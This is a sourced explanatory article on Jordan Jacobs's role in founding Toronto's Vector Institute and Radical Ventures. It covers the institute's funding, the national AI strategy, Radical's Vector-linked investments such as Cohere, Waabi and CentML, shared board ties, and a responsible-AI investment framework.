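# Radical Ventures and the Vector Institute: Jordan Jacobs's role in Toronto AI

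## How the Vector Institute was founded and what Jacobs did

Jordan Jacobs is a Canadian venture capitalist and former entertainment lawyer who helped found two Toronto organisations in 2017. The Vector Institute, an independent non-profit that does research in artificial intelligence (AI), opened in March with money pledged by governments and companies. In June, Jacobs started Radical Ventures, a firm that invests in AI companies, with Tomi Poutanen, a machine learning entrepreneur who had also worked on the plan for Vector. Some researchers around Vector later founded companies that Radical invested in.

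Jacobs came to AI from the entertainment business. According to *Jordan Jacobs*, Radical Ventures' biography of its managing partner, he won a place at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto at 19 and began his career as a technology and entertainment lawyer. Through his company SpyBox Media, he developed *Spectacle*, a music television series hosted by Elvis Costello, and produced it with Elton John's Rocket Pictures. He then co-founded Milq, a service for discovering cultural content that used machine learning to tailor what each person saw.

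In 2016 Jacobs and Poutanen founded Layer 6, a Toronto company that developed AI products for banks, online retailers and media companies. Poutanen brought the technical background. Balakrishnan (2022) recounts in *The Vector Institute at five* that Poutanen had studied with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, sold companies to Microsoft and Yahoo, and built large machine learning systems in Silicon Valley before returning to Canada in 2011. TD Bank bought Layer 6 in January 2018 and made Jacobs its chief AI officer for business and strategy, which suggests that he had handled the business side of Layer 6 while Poutanen handled the technical side.

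### Why Toronto, and why its graduates left

Hinton is the reason all this happened in Toronto. At the University of Toronto he worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. Most of the field had given up on them, but the Toronto group had a breakthrough in speech recognition in 2009. In 2012 two of Hinton's graduate students won an international image recognition contest with a network of many layers, a method now called deep learning. Hinton recalled at a Radical event in 2023 that their error rate was just over half that of the standard techniques (transcript in Coconote's *Insights from Radical AI Founders Event*). In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a small company Hinton and the two students had formed, after a bidding war that reached US$44 million.

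By the time Vector opened, former students and faculty were leading AI groups at Google, Apple, OpenAI and Facebook, and virtually all new PhD graduates were leaving Canada, according to the University of Toronto's *Vector Institute points to Toronto as the global hot spot*. The university gave no count and was making the case for a new institute, so "virtually all" is best read as a strong impression. Jacobs told Henderson (2017), in *Vector Institute aims to play key role in Canada's bid*, that there was demand for up to 5,000 people and that Canada produced 500 a year. He also had a stake in this, since Layer 6 was hiring from the same small pool.

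A venture firm raises a fund from limited partners, investors such as pension funds and banks that leave the choice of companies to the firm. It uses the money to buy shares in young companies, which sell them in successive rounds, starting with a seed round and continuing through Series A, B and C. Most of the companies never get big, so a few winners have to make up for the rest. In an interview with Hemmadi (2023), *Radical's Jordan Jacobs on investing in AI before its breakout moment*, Jacobs put the usual share of big winners at 10 or 20 per cent and estimated that Radical did about twice as well.

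If a firm wants to keep its percentage stake in a successful company, it has to buy more shares in each later funding round, which soon gets expensive. Jacobs's example was a company that raises US$1 billion when Radical owns 20 per cent of it. Radical would need US$200 million to keep that share, out of a fund of US$550 million. Investing early costs far less, but the firm has to hear of companies before other investors do. Venture capitalists call the supply of investment opportunities deal flow, and an institute full of machine learning researchers is an obvious place to look for it.

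### From a cottage dock to the launch

Jacobs told Balakrishnan that Hinton and others had tried to set up an institute in Toronto before and that "no one cared". Edmonton and Montreal already had institutes, now called Amii and Mila, with a head start of a decade or more.

The attempt that succeeded began in 2016. Its first recorded event, which did not involve Jacobs, was a July gathering at the lakeside cottage of Don Walker, chief executive of the car-parts maker Magna. Brendan Frey, a Toronto professor who had worked with Hinton since the 1990s and had founded the biotechnology company Deep Genomics, spoke there to about 30 executives chosen by John Stackhouse of the bank RBC. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau also attended. Frey and his colleagues wanted an AI centre modelled on the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Waterloo, Ontario, but the sums the businesspeople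 had been offering over lunch were far too low. To explain what such researchers now cost, Frey told them that one of his PhD students had just gone to Google on a seven-figure package, half of it in stock.

Magna and RBC each later pledged C$5 million to Vector. The talk on the dock was probably not the only reason, since large Canadian companies were becoming interested in AI anyway. That autumn, both companies also funded NextAI, a separate Toronto programme for AI entrepreneurs, as David Crane noted in IT World Canada's *Will Canada's AI moment slip away?*.

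Jacobs's part began with the weekly meetings, which he remembers taking place across the hall from Hinton's office, in a windowless building he called "very Soviet-era looking". The group lacked someone whom chief executives and ministers would listen to. In October 2016 Poutanen found Ed Clark at a conference of the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups. Clark had retired as chief executive of TD Bank a few years earlier and was advising the office of Ontario's premier, Kathleen Wynne, on government-owned businesses. He heard Poutanen explain how neural networks could improve recommendation engines, such as those that match job-seekers to jobs, and was won over after one more meeting.

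Within a week, according to Balakrishnan, Jacobs met with the Ontario government. He remembers a three-hour meeting in which he felt "grilled as a witness to a murder" while he argued that AI was the most important technology of the future and a Canadian story. This was presumably the meeting with Ontario officials, since the article quotes him just after mentioning the province, but Jacobs does not say who attended, and his memory is the only evidence of how it went.

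Clark meanwhile telephoned the heads of some of Canada's biggest companies and, according to Jacobs, told them they had to sponsor the institute. Clark knew that an appeal to the national interest would persuade them only up to a point, and that they would eventually ask what they got out of it. The need to offer companies something in return shaped Vector. A company could not easily match Google's salaries and build its own research team, but it could join governments in funding a shared institute and get advice, training and a chance to meet the graduates.

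On 7 January 2017 the group went public with an opinion piece in the *Globe and Mail*, a national newspaper, calling for a world-leading AI institute in Toronto and "a very significant funding commitment". IT World Canada counted five authors and named Clark and Hinton. A notice on the University of Toronto's site, *Artificial intelligence is the future, and Canada can seize it* (2017), adds Richard Zemel, a professor of computer science who became Vector's first research director. Neither account names the other two. Jacobs and Poutanen are the natural guess, since they were running the campaign, but without their names the piece is weak evidence of anything Jacobs did.

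The plan was largely settled before the launch. It called for the institute to graduate more AI PhDs and master's students than any other in the world and to become the engine of an AI "super cluster" in southern Ontario. The launch announcement, Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017), repeats both aims in nearly the same words.

The Vector Institute launched on 30 March 2017, less than twelve weeks after the opinion piece, at the MaRS Discovery District, an innovation centre in downtown Toronto. The federal finance minister, Bill Morneau, attended with Premier Wynne and the mayor, John Tory. Hinton became chief scientific adviser. Clark became chair of the board, a post he still holds, and Jacobs took one of the other eleven seats. Poutanen, Frey, Zemel and Hinton were not on the board.

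### Who gets the credit

Accounts of who founded Vector differ a good deal, and the differences tend to follow who is telling the story.

Hinton wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, his slides for the University of Toronto's Governing Council, that Poutanen, Jacobs and Zemel "decided to raise money for an independent machine learning institute" and then recruited Clark and other professors to help. He does not list himself. Radical Ventures describes Vector as a concept that Jacobs devised with Poutanen and Hinton, and does not mention Zemel. Wikipedia's article, *Vector Institute (Canada)*, lists three professors as the founders: Frey, Hinton and Raquel Urtasun, a specialist in self-driving cars. Jacobs and Poutanen are not among them.

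The university's president, Meric Gertler, came close to Radical's version in 2023, when he credited the concept to Jacobs, Poutanen, Hinton, Clark and "a few others". But he was introducing Jacobs at a Radical event, and people who introduce a speaker usually work from the speaker's biography. Balakrishnan names a larger group than any of these accounts, calling the ten people in a photograph from the launch the founding members. They are Jacobs, Poutanen and Clark from business, and seven researchers, including Hinton, Zemel, Frey and Urtasun.

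Hinton's slides deserve the most weight. He was there, he was addressing people who knew the others involved, and he gave away credit that he could easily have kept. Clark's recollection also fits. In a speech to a Toronto business audience, Clark (2018), in *AI is Working*, said that Poutanen and Jacobs had approached him to help them and a group of university scientists create Vector. (He called his own part "a small supporting role", which is hard to square with all those telephone calls.)

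Hinton, however, credits the three men only with deciding to raise the money, and doesn't say who had the idea. Radical's word "devised" is too strong. The best evidence against it comes from Jacobs himself, who has said that the researchers had tried to create something similar before. Frey was also pitching an institute to executives three months before Clark met Poutanen.

Jacobs and Poutanen changed the fundraising. They turned a plan that professors had failed to sell into one that a retired bank chief would sell for them, and Jacobs made the case to the province. Wikipedia's list is better read as a list of the people whose scientific reputations the sponsors were paying for.

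### What the funders pledged

The early accounts of Vector's funding differ, and none matches the C$135 million Vector cites today. Every sum in the table is a pledge.

| Account | Ontario | Federal government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Institute, launch announcement, March 2017 | C$50 million | an unstated share of C$125 million | over C$80 million over ten years |
| CFJC Today, launch day | C$50 million | up to C$50 million | C$80 million |
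| Henderson, June 2017 | nearly C$100 million together with Ottawa | (see Ontario) | close to C$90 million |
| Hinton, undated slides | C$50 million, plus about C$20 million for training | about C$40 million | about C$80 million |

The list of sponsors in the launch announcement supports the companies' figure. Eleven platinum sponsors, including Google, Nvidia, Shopify and four big Canadian banks, pledged C$5 million each. Eleven gold sponsors pledged C$2.5 million each and two silver sponsors C$500,000 each, which brings the total to C$83.5 million. Eight bronze sponsors, including Layer 6, promised C$20,000 a year.

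Hinton's amounts add up to about C$190 million, C$55 million more than the Vector Institute's figure. Most of the difference comes from the number of years counted. Vector describes its C$135 million as commitments over the first five years, whereas the companies' C$80 million covered ten. This fits Clark's account that the contracts ran for five years, with an option to renew. In 2022 Vector announced that 24 founding sponsors would renew until 2027, for about C$40 million.

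So roughly C$40 million of company money belongs to the first five years. With C$50 million from Ontario and about C$40 million from Ottawa, the total without the training money is about C$130 million, which matches Vector's figure to within the rounding in Hinton's numbers. This is a reconstruction, because Vector does not break its figure down.

Ontario may have later cut the training money. Balakrishnan reports that in 2019 the province reduced a five-year allotment, dating from 2017, from C$30 million to C$10 million, but she does not give its purpose, and the original amount differs from Hinton's figure. The allotment seems to have been separate from the C$50 million launch pledge, because the pledge and the remaining C$10 million add up to the C$60 million that the province gave as its total allocation in 2022.

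Vector had booked about C$45 million in Ontario grants by 2022. Its total revenue rose from C$14.9 million in its first year to C$33.6 million in the year to March 2022. Companies supplied nearly C$9.7 million of the later figure. The original company pledges would have averaged about C$8.4 million a year over ten years, so sponsors as a group were paying at around the promised rate, although some had left and others had joined by then.

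### Did Jacobs help to write the national strategy?

Radical Ventures also claims that Jacobs, its managing partner, helped write the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the federal programme that pays for part of Vector's work. Ottawa announced the strategy in the March 2017 budget, with C$125 million over five years, and chose the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that funds long-term science, to run it. The money was to pay for 40 to 50 senior research posts and for graduate training at institutes in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton.

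Jacobs went further in June 2017, telling Henderson that Vector could claim the idea for the strategy, since the federal government had been looking for a way to support AI.

The timing makes this somewhat plausible. The opinion piece appeared in January, the budget in March, and Morneau came to Vector's launch about a week later. The Department of Finance Canada's news release for that day, *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), presents the strategy and the institute together and describes CIFAR as supporting Vector's core activities. A group with a ready-made institute, willing sponsors and Hinton's name would have been useful to officials looking for something to fund.

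But by Jacobs's own account, Ottawa already wanted to support AI, and it had been doing so for a long time. *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence* (Smith, 2017) describes how CIFAR set up its first AI programme in 1983. CIFAR kept backing neural network research when it was unfashionable. In September 2016, a month before Poutanen met Clark, a federal research fund gave three Montreal institutions C$93.6 million for work on deep learning, an amount equal to three-quarters of the funding for the whole national strategy.

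University administrators and executives from start-ups and large corporations were also lobbying for AI money, according to Hemmadi (2022) in *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* David McFarlane, then policy director to the federal innovation minister, remembered the strategy as "an easy one to back", but said it was difficult to fit the "active regional lobbies" into one national programme.

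Alberta was one of those regions, and Jonathan Schaeffer, dean of science at the University of Alberta, wrote on his blog that he was "livid" when he read the opinion piece. He sent the *Globe and Mail* a politer letter, *Artificial intelligence in Canada* (Schaeffer, 2017), in which he asked why the Toronto group had ignored Canada's existing centres of expertise. He cited a ranking of computer science departments that put Alberta third in the world in AI and machine learning and Toronto seventh. The group had complained that Toronto's machine learning researchers were scattered across crowded buildings. Schaeffer replied that this was the University of Toronto's problem and that solving it would bring little national benefit. He was defending his own university, but the ranking was public and the Montreal grant that he also mentioned was real.

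The programme that Ottawa announced two months later looks more like Schaeffer's letter than the opinion piece, with three cities, a scientific pioneer in each, and a national body in charge of the money. Nothing suggests that the letter caused this, and the regional lobbies that McFarlane remembered are enough to explain it. If Vector's founders supplied the idea for the strategy, Ottawa still changed its focus on Toronto, which they had argued for hardest.

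The only source for the "helped author" claim is Jacobs's own firm. His name appears neither in the federal news release nor in McFarlane's published recollections. He may well have advised officials or commented on drafts, which "helped author" could loosely describe. It is safer to say that he and his colleagues lobbied well for a Toronto institute while the federal government was already looking for ways to spend on AI, and that Toronto got about a third of the money.

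## How researchers around Vector became founders backed by Radical

Jacobs told Hemmadi in 2023 that Radical backs technical leaders who are making products for customers. He said the firm doesn't fund blue-sky research, and "that's why we created Vector".

As Jacobs describes it, the path from researcher to founder starts well before there is a company. Radical's partners know researchers working in Toronto and talk with them about what they might build. Radical then buys shares when the company starts, and bigger investors buy in later at higher prices. He also says founders will accept worse terms from Radical than the top funds offer because of the help it provides.

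At least one of Radical's limited partners invested partly because of these connections. In *Seeding the Future*, CPP Investments, which invests Canada's national pension fund, lists "founders with exceptional access" among its reasons for backing the firm, meaning that Radical's leaders are deeply embedded in Canada's main AI institutions and talent networks. A pension fund will naturally describe its own investment favourably, but it could have done so without citing this access.

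How much of the access came from Vector is harder to say, and the answer differs from company to company.

### Waabi

Raquel Urtasun has closer ties to Vector than any other founder Radical has backed from outside the firm. She co-founded Vector and is a professor at the University of Toronto. In 2017 she also joined Uber to run its self-driving division's Toronto lab. Hinton told Balakrishnan that Urtasun had persuaded Uber to put the lab there, next to Vector.

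Uber also became a Vector sponsor, and some people objected to this and to Urtasun joining a foreign company. In *Solving self-driving*, Jacobs recalls replying at the time that Urtasun had many offers to leave, and that start-ups would inevitably follow if she, her students and a strong team stayed in Toronto. He published this recollection the week Waabi launched, after his prediction had come true. Still, he could point to several start-ups by people from Uber's Toronto lab.

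Uber sold its self-driving division to a US competitor, Aurora Innovation, in December 2020, but the Toronto research team did not go with it. Six months later Urtasun launched Waabi to build software for self-driving trucks, with a team that had followed her from Uber. Balakrishnan (2021), in *AI superstar Raquel Urtasun launches autonomous-vehicle startup with US$83.5M round*, reports that the US firm Khosla Ventures led the Series A. Radical invested alongside Uber, Aurora, the federal government's Business Development Bank of Canada and OMERS Ventures, the venture arm of an Ontario pension fund. Hinton also invested, as did Sanja Fidler, another Vector co-founder, who ran AI research in Toronto for the chip company Nvidia. Balakrishnan does not say how much Radical invested.

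Waabi therefore came out of a corporate laboratory that had closed and was not a spin-out of Vector. Vector did give Urtasun standing with investors. She told Balakrishnan that the institute came up frequently when she was seeking Canadian backers.

In January 2026 Waabi raised a US$750 million Series C. According to *Waabi secures $1 Billion in new funding to lead Physical AI revolution* (Urtasun, 2026), Khosla and G2 Venture Partners led the round, and Radical was one of 16 investors named. The US$1 billion in the title includes a US$250 million pledge from Uber, which Uber will pay only if Waabi meets milestones in putting robotaxis on the road (Kahn, 2026, *Waabi raises up to $1 billion and partners with Uber*). Waabi declined to disclose its valuation.

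### CentML

Gennady Pekhimenko was a Vector faculty member and an assistant professor at the University of Toronto when he started CentML in 2022. The company's software got more work out of the chips that run AI models, so customers could rent fewer or cheaper chips.

The idea came from Pekhimenko's university laboratory. Two of his three co-founders, Anand Jayarajan and Shang Wang, were PhD students there, and the third, Akbar Nurlybayev, was an old friend from the university's Russian-speaking community. In Zucker's (2024) profile of the company for the Faculty of Arts & Science, Pekhimenko thanked the Department of Computer Science, and the profile did not mention Vector. This is weak evidence against a role for Vector, because a faculty's news service is a likely place to thank one of its departments.

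Radical's terms are clearer for CentML than for any of its other Toronto deals. *Nvidia's deal to buy Canadian AI startup CentML could top US$400M* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Radical incubated the company, or helped set it up. Radical also provided all of its US$3.5 million pre-seed round, the funding that comes before a seed round, in June 2022. According to corporate filings, CentML was worth a little under US$13 million just after that round, so Radical must have bought about 27 per cent of it. *CentML Takes on Global AI Chip Bottleneck* (Katz), Radical's own announcement a year later, calls the same US$3.5 million a founding seed investment.

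The company raised US$27 million in a second, larger round in October 2023, led by Gradient Ventures, Google's AI fund. According to Balakrishnan (2023), in *Toronto AI startup CentML raises US$27M from Google, Nvidia*, Radical invested again, alongside Nvidia, Deloitte Ventures and Thomson Reuters Ventures. This time the filings imply a value of just over US$60 million. The new shares made up nearly half the company, which would have cut Radical's original stake to about 15 per cent, not counting the shares it bought in this round.

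CentML no longer exists as an independent company. Nvidia bought it in June 2025, and BetaKit's *Nvidia acquires Canadian AI efficiency startup CentML* (2025) gives 17 July 2025 as the date on which its operations were to end. All four founders went to Nvidia, along with at least 15 engineers. Nvidia did not announce a price. Two people with knowledge of the deal told Hemmadi that it was worth well over US$300 million to shareholders, and possibly more than US$400 million if the business met certain targets. At US$300 million, a 15 per cent stake would have brought Radical about US$45 million, three years after it paid US$3.5 million. (This is rough. It ignores shares set aside for staff and any special rights that investors held.)

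Neither Katz nor Zucker explains how Pekhimenko and Radical met. He was not in the group that founded Vector, so the partners may well have met him through the institute, or just as easily through the university.

### Cohere

Cohere, which builds large language models for businesses, is Radical's best-known investment in Toronto and the one in which people most often assume Vector played a role. Vector's supporters like to cite Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, as the kind of talent the institute keeps in the city.

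All three founders studied computer science at the University of Toronto. Nick Frosst graduated in 2016 and Gomez in 2018, while Ivan Zhang studied there from 2014 to 2016, according to the university's *Startup launched by U of T alumni helps companies' computers talk* (2021). None of them appears to have held a post at Vector. Jacobs has written and spoken about Cohere's origins many times and would have good reason to mention one, but in *Cohere raises $40 million Series A financing* he introduces them as two former Google Brain researchers and an engineer from another start-up.

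Hinton ran the Toronto laboratory of Google Brain, Google's AI research group. In *Rogue to vogue*, Hemmadi (2023) describes how the founders met there. Frosst had taken Hinton's introductory course on neural networks as a student, then worked for Google in Waterloo. Steve Woods, who led Google's engineering in Canada, remembers Hinton calling to ask for "two machine-learning geniuses who are also good software engineers". Frosst got one of the jobs and met Gomez at Google Brain.

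By then Gomez had helped invent the transformer, a neural network that processes words in context instead of one at a time. It underlies ChatGPT and Cohere's models. Vector can't have contributed much to the invention, because Gomez did that work as a Google intern in California and the paper came out in June 2017, less than three months after Vector opened.

Gomez spent time at Vector in his last year or so as an undergraduate. He joked to Balakrishnan that Cohere owed its success to late nights with the institute's coffee machine and chicken wings from a nearby hospital cafeteria. More seriously, he described watching Vector draw back professors and students who had left, while he was deciding between Toronto and staying in England, where he had gone to Oxford. Frosst says one reason Toronto is a good place for an AI company is the chance to work with Vector's researchers. Both men are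 explaining why Cohere is in Toronto. Vector contributed to that, but this is different from producing the company's founders.

Jacobs has described Radical's part several times, and his own role is larger in the later accounts. In May 2021, he wrote in *Humanity's Greatest Invention* that Radical had worked with Cohere's three founders before they incorporated and had "invested on day 1". In February 2022, an editor's note to Toews's *Language Is The Next Great Frontier In AI* on Radical's blog added that Jacobs had encouraged them to found the company. In July 2023, he told Hemmadi that Cohere was "a thesis we had in late 2018, early 2019". The thesis was that OpenAI was tied to Microsoft's cloud, so somebody should build language models for everyone who used a different one. He said Radical then met the team and worked with them for six months before there was a company.

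Gomez told Hemmadi that by mid-2019 he could see plenty of uses for transformers inside Google and was surprised not to see them everywhere else, so he and his co-founders started their own company.

Both accounts fit the dates. Cohere incorporated in late 2019. About six months earlier, Gomez was becoming impatient and Jacobs had just left TD Bank, in May 2019, to invest full-time. Jacobs may have had the idea first, as he says, but plenty of people who had read the transformer paper were having similar ideas, and the three founders were unusual in being able to carry them out. Radical was certainly the first investor. U of T News' *Jordan Jacobs on AI's 'profound' implications, responsible development* quotes Jacobs saying that Radical wrote the "very first cheque" in 2019, and Hemmadi reports the same. Neither source gives the amount.

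### How much of the portfolio comes from Vector

At least two other Radical companies have a founder with a documented place at Vector.

Intrepid Labs, a 2023 University of Toronto spin-out, uses AI and laboratory robots to work out how best to formulate drugs. One of its founders is Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist whom Toronto recruited from Harvard. In a 2021 newsletter, Jacobs and his colleagues already described him as a professor at the university and Vector and a scientific adviser to Radical. *Toronto AI drug developer Intrepid launches with US$7M in seed funding* (Reevely, 2025) reports that Radical led the first round, of US$4 million, and Avant Bio, a New York firm, led the next, of US$7 million.

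Signal 1, which makes AI software for hospitals, is a less typical case. VC Sheet's *Tomi Poutanen* lists its co-founder and chief executive as Poutanen, who also co-founded Vector and Radical. The company belongs in the count, but Radical probably didn't need Vector to find him.

That makes four companies with a Vector-affiliated founder: Waabi, CentML, Intrepid Labs and Signal 1. F4 Fund lists 50 holdings in Radical's portfolio, while Venture Capital Archive puts the number at about 80, so the four companies make up between 5 and 8 per cent. Including Cohere, because of Gomez's time as a student, raises the share to between 6 and 10 per cent. These figures are minimums, because founders of other companies may have held less visible posts, such as student or postdoctoral fellow.

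The true figure could be much higher without changing the overall conclusion, since most of Radical's companies are outside Toronto. Clera's *Radical Ventures* lists 43 companies, ten of them in the city. The list omits Waabi and CentML, so the Toronto count should be at least twelve. One of Radical's 2026 investments, a London laboratory called Inherent, has a co-founder who spent nearly a decade at Google's DeepMind, according to Radical Ventures' *Inherent*.

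However, a count of companies probably understates what the Toronto connections are worth to Radical. The big winners matter most, and CPP Investments names Cohere and Waabi first among the Canadian leaders in Radical's portfolio.

### Friendship or the institute?

Jacobs attributes the deals to friendship. He told Balakrishnan that "your true friends" are "the ones you knew before you were famous", and added that these researchers know who supported them when no one else would.

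The remark is a bit generous as history. Google had already bought Hinton's company by the time Jacobs was campaigning for Vector in 2016, and Hinton was well known in the AI industry, though perhaps not to Canadian bankers. The remark fits Gomez and Frosst better, since Radical was talking to them before they had a company.

The friendships among the researchers are also older than either organisation. In 2004 CIFAR gave Hinton C$2.5 million over five years for a programme on neural networks, and every summer it brought students and professors together for a five-day school. In the early years about 15 of them met in a small conference room in Toronto. Hemmadi writes that Urtasun attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI. Poutanen also had old ties to Hinton. Jacobs, who had no such ties, probably got to know many of these people through the campaign for Vector.

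Waabi and Cohere might have reached Radical even if Vector had never opened, because Jacobs would still have spent months with Hinton and his colleagues, trying to raise money for them. The institute probably mattered more for CentML and Intrepid Labs, because Pekhimenko and Aspuru-Guzik were not among Vector's founders. Clark, Vector's chairman, says the institute helped recruit Aspuru-Guzik from Harvard.

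Vector's co-founders have also invested in each other's companies. Hinton and Fidler invested in both Waabi and Cohere, and Urtasun invested in Cohere. Hinton and Urtasun told Balakrishnan that they had used personal money, not a fund, while Fidler declined to comment. None of them has said how much they invested. Cohere also attracted well-known researchers with no role at Vector, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, so admiration for the technology must have been part of the reason. But Li also had a tie to Radical, having founded another company in its portfolio.

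Friendship does not explain who set the terms later on. Other firms led all of these rounds:

| Company | Round | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| Waabi | US$83.5 million Series A, June 2021 | Khosla Ventures |
| Cohere | US$40 million Series A, autumn 2021 | Index Ventures |
| Cohere | US$125 million Series B, February 2022 | Tiger Global |
| Cohere | US$270 million Series C, June 2023 | Inovia Capital |
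| CentML | US$27 million seed, October 2023 | Gradient Ventures |
| Intrepid Labs | US$7 million seed, announced May 2025 | Avant Bio |
| Waabi | US$750 million Series C, January 2026 | Khosla Ventures and G2 Venture Partners |

Radical took part in at least five of the seven rounds. The lead investor normally negotiates the price, so these rounds are decent evidence that Radical's partners were not simply overpaying for shares in their friends' companies.

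Some of the outside investors, though, had ties to Vector or to Hinton. Steve Woods, the partner who led Cohere's Series C for Inovia, was the man Hinton had called for machine-learning geniuses. In the 2023 round for CentML, a Vector researcher's company, the named investors apart from Radical were all Vector sponsors or sponsors' venture arms.

How close a founder was to Vector also did little to predict how good a position Radical got. Urtasun had helped found the institute with Jacobs, yet Radical was one of many investors in Waabi's first big round. Radical was the only investor in the first round of CentML, the company of Pekhimenko, an ordinary faculty member. The most likely reason is that Urtasun was already a star and had Uber and Khosla ready to invest, whereas hardly any other investors were looking at CentML in 2022.

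## Boards, funders and programmes that Vector and Radical share

The formal links between Vector and Radical run mostly through two people, Jacobs and Clark, and one bank, TD.

Jacobs served on Vector's board for about 16 months at most. He joined at the launch in March 2017. In an annual report that runs to July 2018, Vector Institute (2018) thanked him and four other founding directors for their work in its "inaugural year" and listed a board without them. Vector now names him among its former directors, though some out-of-date biographies still call him a director.

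While Jacobs was on Vector's board, he also ran Layer 6, one of its sponsors, and from June 2017 he invested through Radical. In January 2018 he became an executive at TD, a much larger sponsor. If his seat ever put him in a conflict of interest, it was probably during this period. But Radical was still a small pool of money from its founders and a few outside investors, and it backed Cohere, Waabi and CentML only after he had left the board.

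Clark's overlap matters more. He joined Radical as a partner in May 2019, two years after becoming Vector's chair. Radical Ventures (2019) disclosed both men's ties to Vector when it announced its new US$350 million fund, describing Clark as Vector's chairman and putting Jacobs's part in founding Vector directly under the headline. Clark was to mentor and advise the companies Radical had invested in and introduce them to people he knew. That is different from choosing investments, but the announcement did not cover his pay, any share of the profits or how long he would stay. He remained Vector's chair and signed the chair's message in the Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026).

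Radical also hired Salim Teja that month, from a senior post at MaRS, the innovation centre where Vector had its offices.

Jacobs joined the board of CIFAR, which runs the research part of the national strategy, a month after the fund's launch. CIFAR confirmed the appointment at its June 2019 meeting (Farrow, 2019, *CIFAR welcomes three eminent Canadian business leaders to Board of Directors*). He had left Vector's board most of a year earlier, so he never held both seats at once. Still, CIFAR passes federal money to Vector. In the year to March 2020, Vector recorded C$5.5 million in federal grants, a fifth of its revenue.

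He has since left that board too. CIFAR's *Leadership* page lists him as a director emeritus, an honorary title for "former long-standing Board members", which suggests he served for some years. Radical Ventures still calls him a CIFAR director.

| | Vector | TD Bank | Radical | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs | Director from March 2017, gone by the 2018 annual report | Executive, January 2018 to May 2019 | Co-founder, June 2017 | Director from June 2019, now emeritus |
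| Clark | Chair since March 2017 | Former chief executive | Partner from May 2019 | None listed |
| Poutanen | Co-founder, no board seat | Co-founder of Layer 6, which TD bought | Co-founder, adviser to the 2019 fund | None listed |

### TD Bank's several roles

TD was one of eleven companies that each pledged C$5 million to Vector at the launch, about 6 per cent of what companies promised. Vector publishes only the total it receives from industry, which was C$7.7 million in its first year, C$12.5 million in its second and C$8.7 million in its third. If TD paid its pledge evenly over ten years, it gave C$500,000 a year, between 4 and 6 per cent of those totals, which Vector would have missed but could have survived without.

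TD bought Layer 6 ten months after Vector's launch. Layer 6 had made its own pledge to Vector of C$20,000 a year. Vector Institute (2019) still lists the two as separate sponsors, with TD in the top tier and Layer 6 in the bottom one, and does not mention that TD owned Layer 6. By then Vector was asking its bottom-tier sponsors for time and expertise instead of cash, so Layer 6 may have paid very little.

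In May 2019, TD became a limited partner in Radical's new fund. The other main investors were two pension managers, CPP Investments and PSP Investments, and Wittington Investments, a private holding company. Radical did not disclose how much each invested. One of the fund's advisers was Maks Volkovs, who had co-founded Layer 6, a company TD owned, and was still its head of AI.

There is an ordinary explanation for these roles, even though they look like a scheme when listed together. TD had bought Jacobs's company and employed him for 16 months, and it gave him money to invest when he left to become a full-time investor. Companies often back executives they know. TD didn't need Vector for any of this, and as a limited partner it had no say in which companies Radical chose.

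TD got the package that Vector offered every sponsor. It included job fairs, workshops for executives and private meetings where a company could take a technical problem to a researcher. Vector also held technical workshops almost every month, where its researchers sometimes presented work before publishing it. By the spring of 2019, more than 800 people from over 40 sponsors had attended Vector's programmes.

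Vector was openly selling early knowledge of its research. The buyers included Georgian Partners, a Toronto investment firm that had pledged C$2.5 million, and Google, whose AI fund later led a funding round for CentML. Radical was not on the 2019 list of sponsors, but its founders had access through Layer 6. Investors who had never sat on Vector's board could buy much of the same access.

### The Responsible AI for Startups framework

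The best-documented joint project of Radical and the Vector Institute is Responsible AI for Startups, a spreadsheet meant to help investors judge what harm a young company's technology might do and whether the company is ready to prevent it. Radical released it in London on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

Radical's staff wrote the framework. Hemmadi (2023) reports in *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool to help investors* that they spent about six months adapting the firm's own practice for other funds to use. Vector supplied technical expertise. In Radical's launch post, *Underwriting Responsible AI*, Morris and Rosenberg write that the two organisations worked to make the framework fit Vector's published principles on trust and safety. Vector was also to keep the evaluations of AI models up to date and advise on ways to reduce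 risks.

The spreadsheet is a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong with a score for each. An investor works through three areas:

- **Social and ethical impact:** whether someone could use the product, deliberately or not, in ways that hurt people or violate their rights.
- **Regulation:** whether the company can comply with rules on privacy, intellectual property and liability.
- **Technical risk:** how much scientific and real-world evidence there is that the product works.

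The investor scores each threat by how likely and how serious it is, then considers what the company could do about it. For a start-up whose software reads medical scans, the investor might decide that missed tumours are unlikely but very serious, and that the remedy is a trial in several hospitals. Paying for that trial could change how much the company needs to raise. This is the most practical part of the design, because it includes the cost of safety in the deal while the company can still raise the money.

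The scores go to the fund's investment committee for discussion, and there is no pass mark. Radical did not tell other funds which applications to avoid. Each investor judges both the danger and the remedy, so one who badly wants a deal can score it generously. Aaron Rosenberg, the Radical partner who co-wrote the launch post, told Hemmadi that a founder's reaction to the questions is useful in itself, since those who welcome them are "all the more attractive to us".

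There is little evidence that the framework has changed anything. Hemmadi reports that Radical had turned down some start-ups over safety risks before the release, but does not name them. Reports of other funds using the framework are hard to find. Andres Rojas, who worked on it as Vector's then director of applied AI projects, doubted that they would. He expected start-ups to use it more than investors would, because venture firms would "try to come up with their own thing, just for a branding exercise".

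In June 2024, the World Economic Forum published another guide, the *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors*. CPP Investments, one of Radical's limited partners, collaborated on it through its research institute. Some funds may be using Radical's spreadsheet privately and would have little reason to announce it.

Jacobs has also said that he supports clear and consistent regulation of AI. In October 2023, by contrast, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that counted "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the enemies of progress. Jacobs may well be sincere, but his position is also less of a sacrifice than it might seem, because companies that sell AI to hospitals and banks win customers more easily when everybody knows the rules. The spreadsheet is voluntary, so it can't replace regulation, and an investor can't sensibly fill in the part on compliance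 until governments have decided what companies must comply with.

### The conflict-of-interest question

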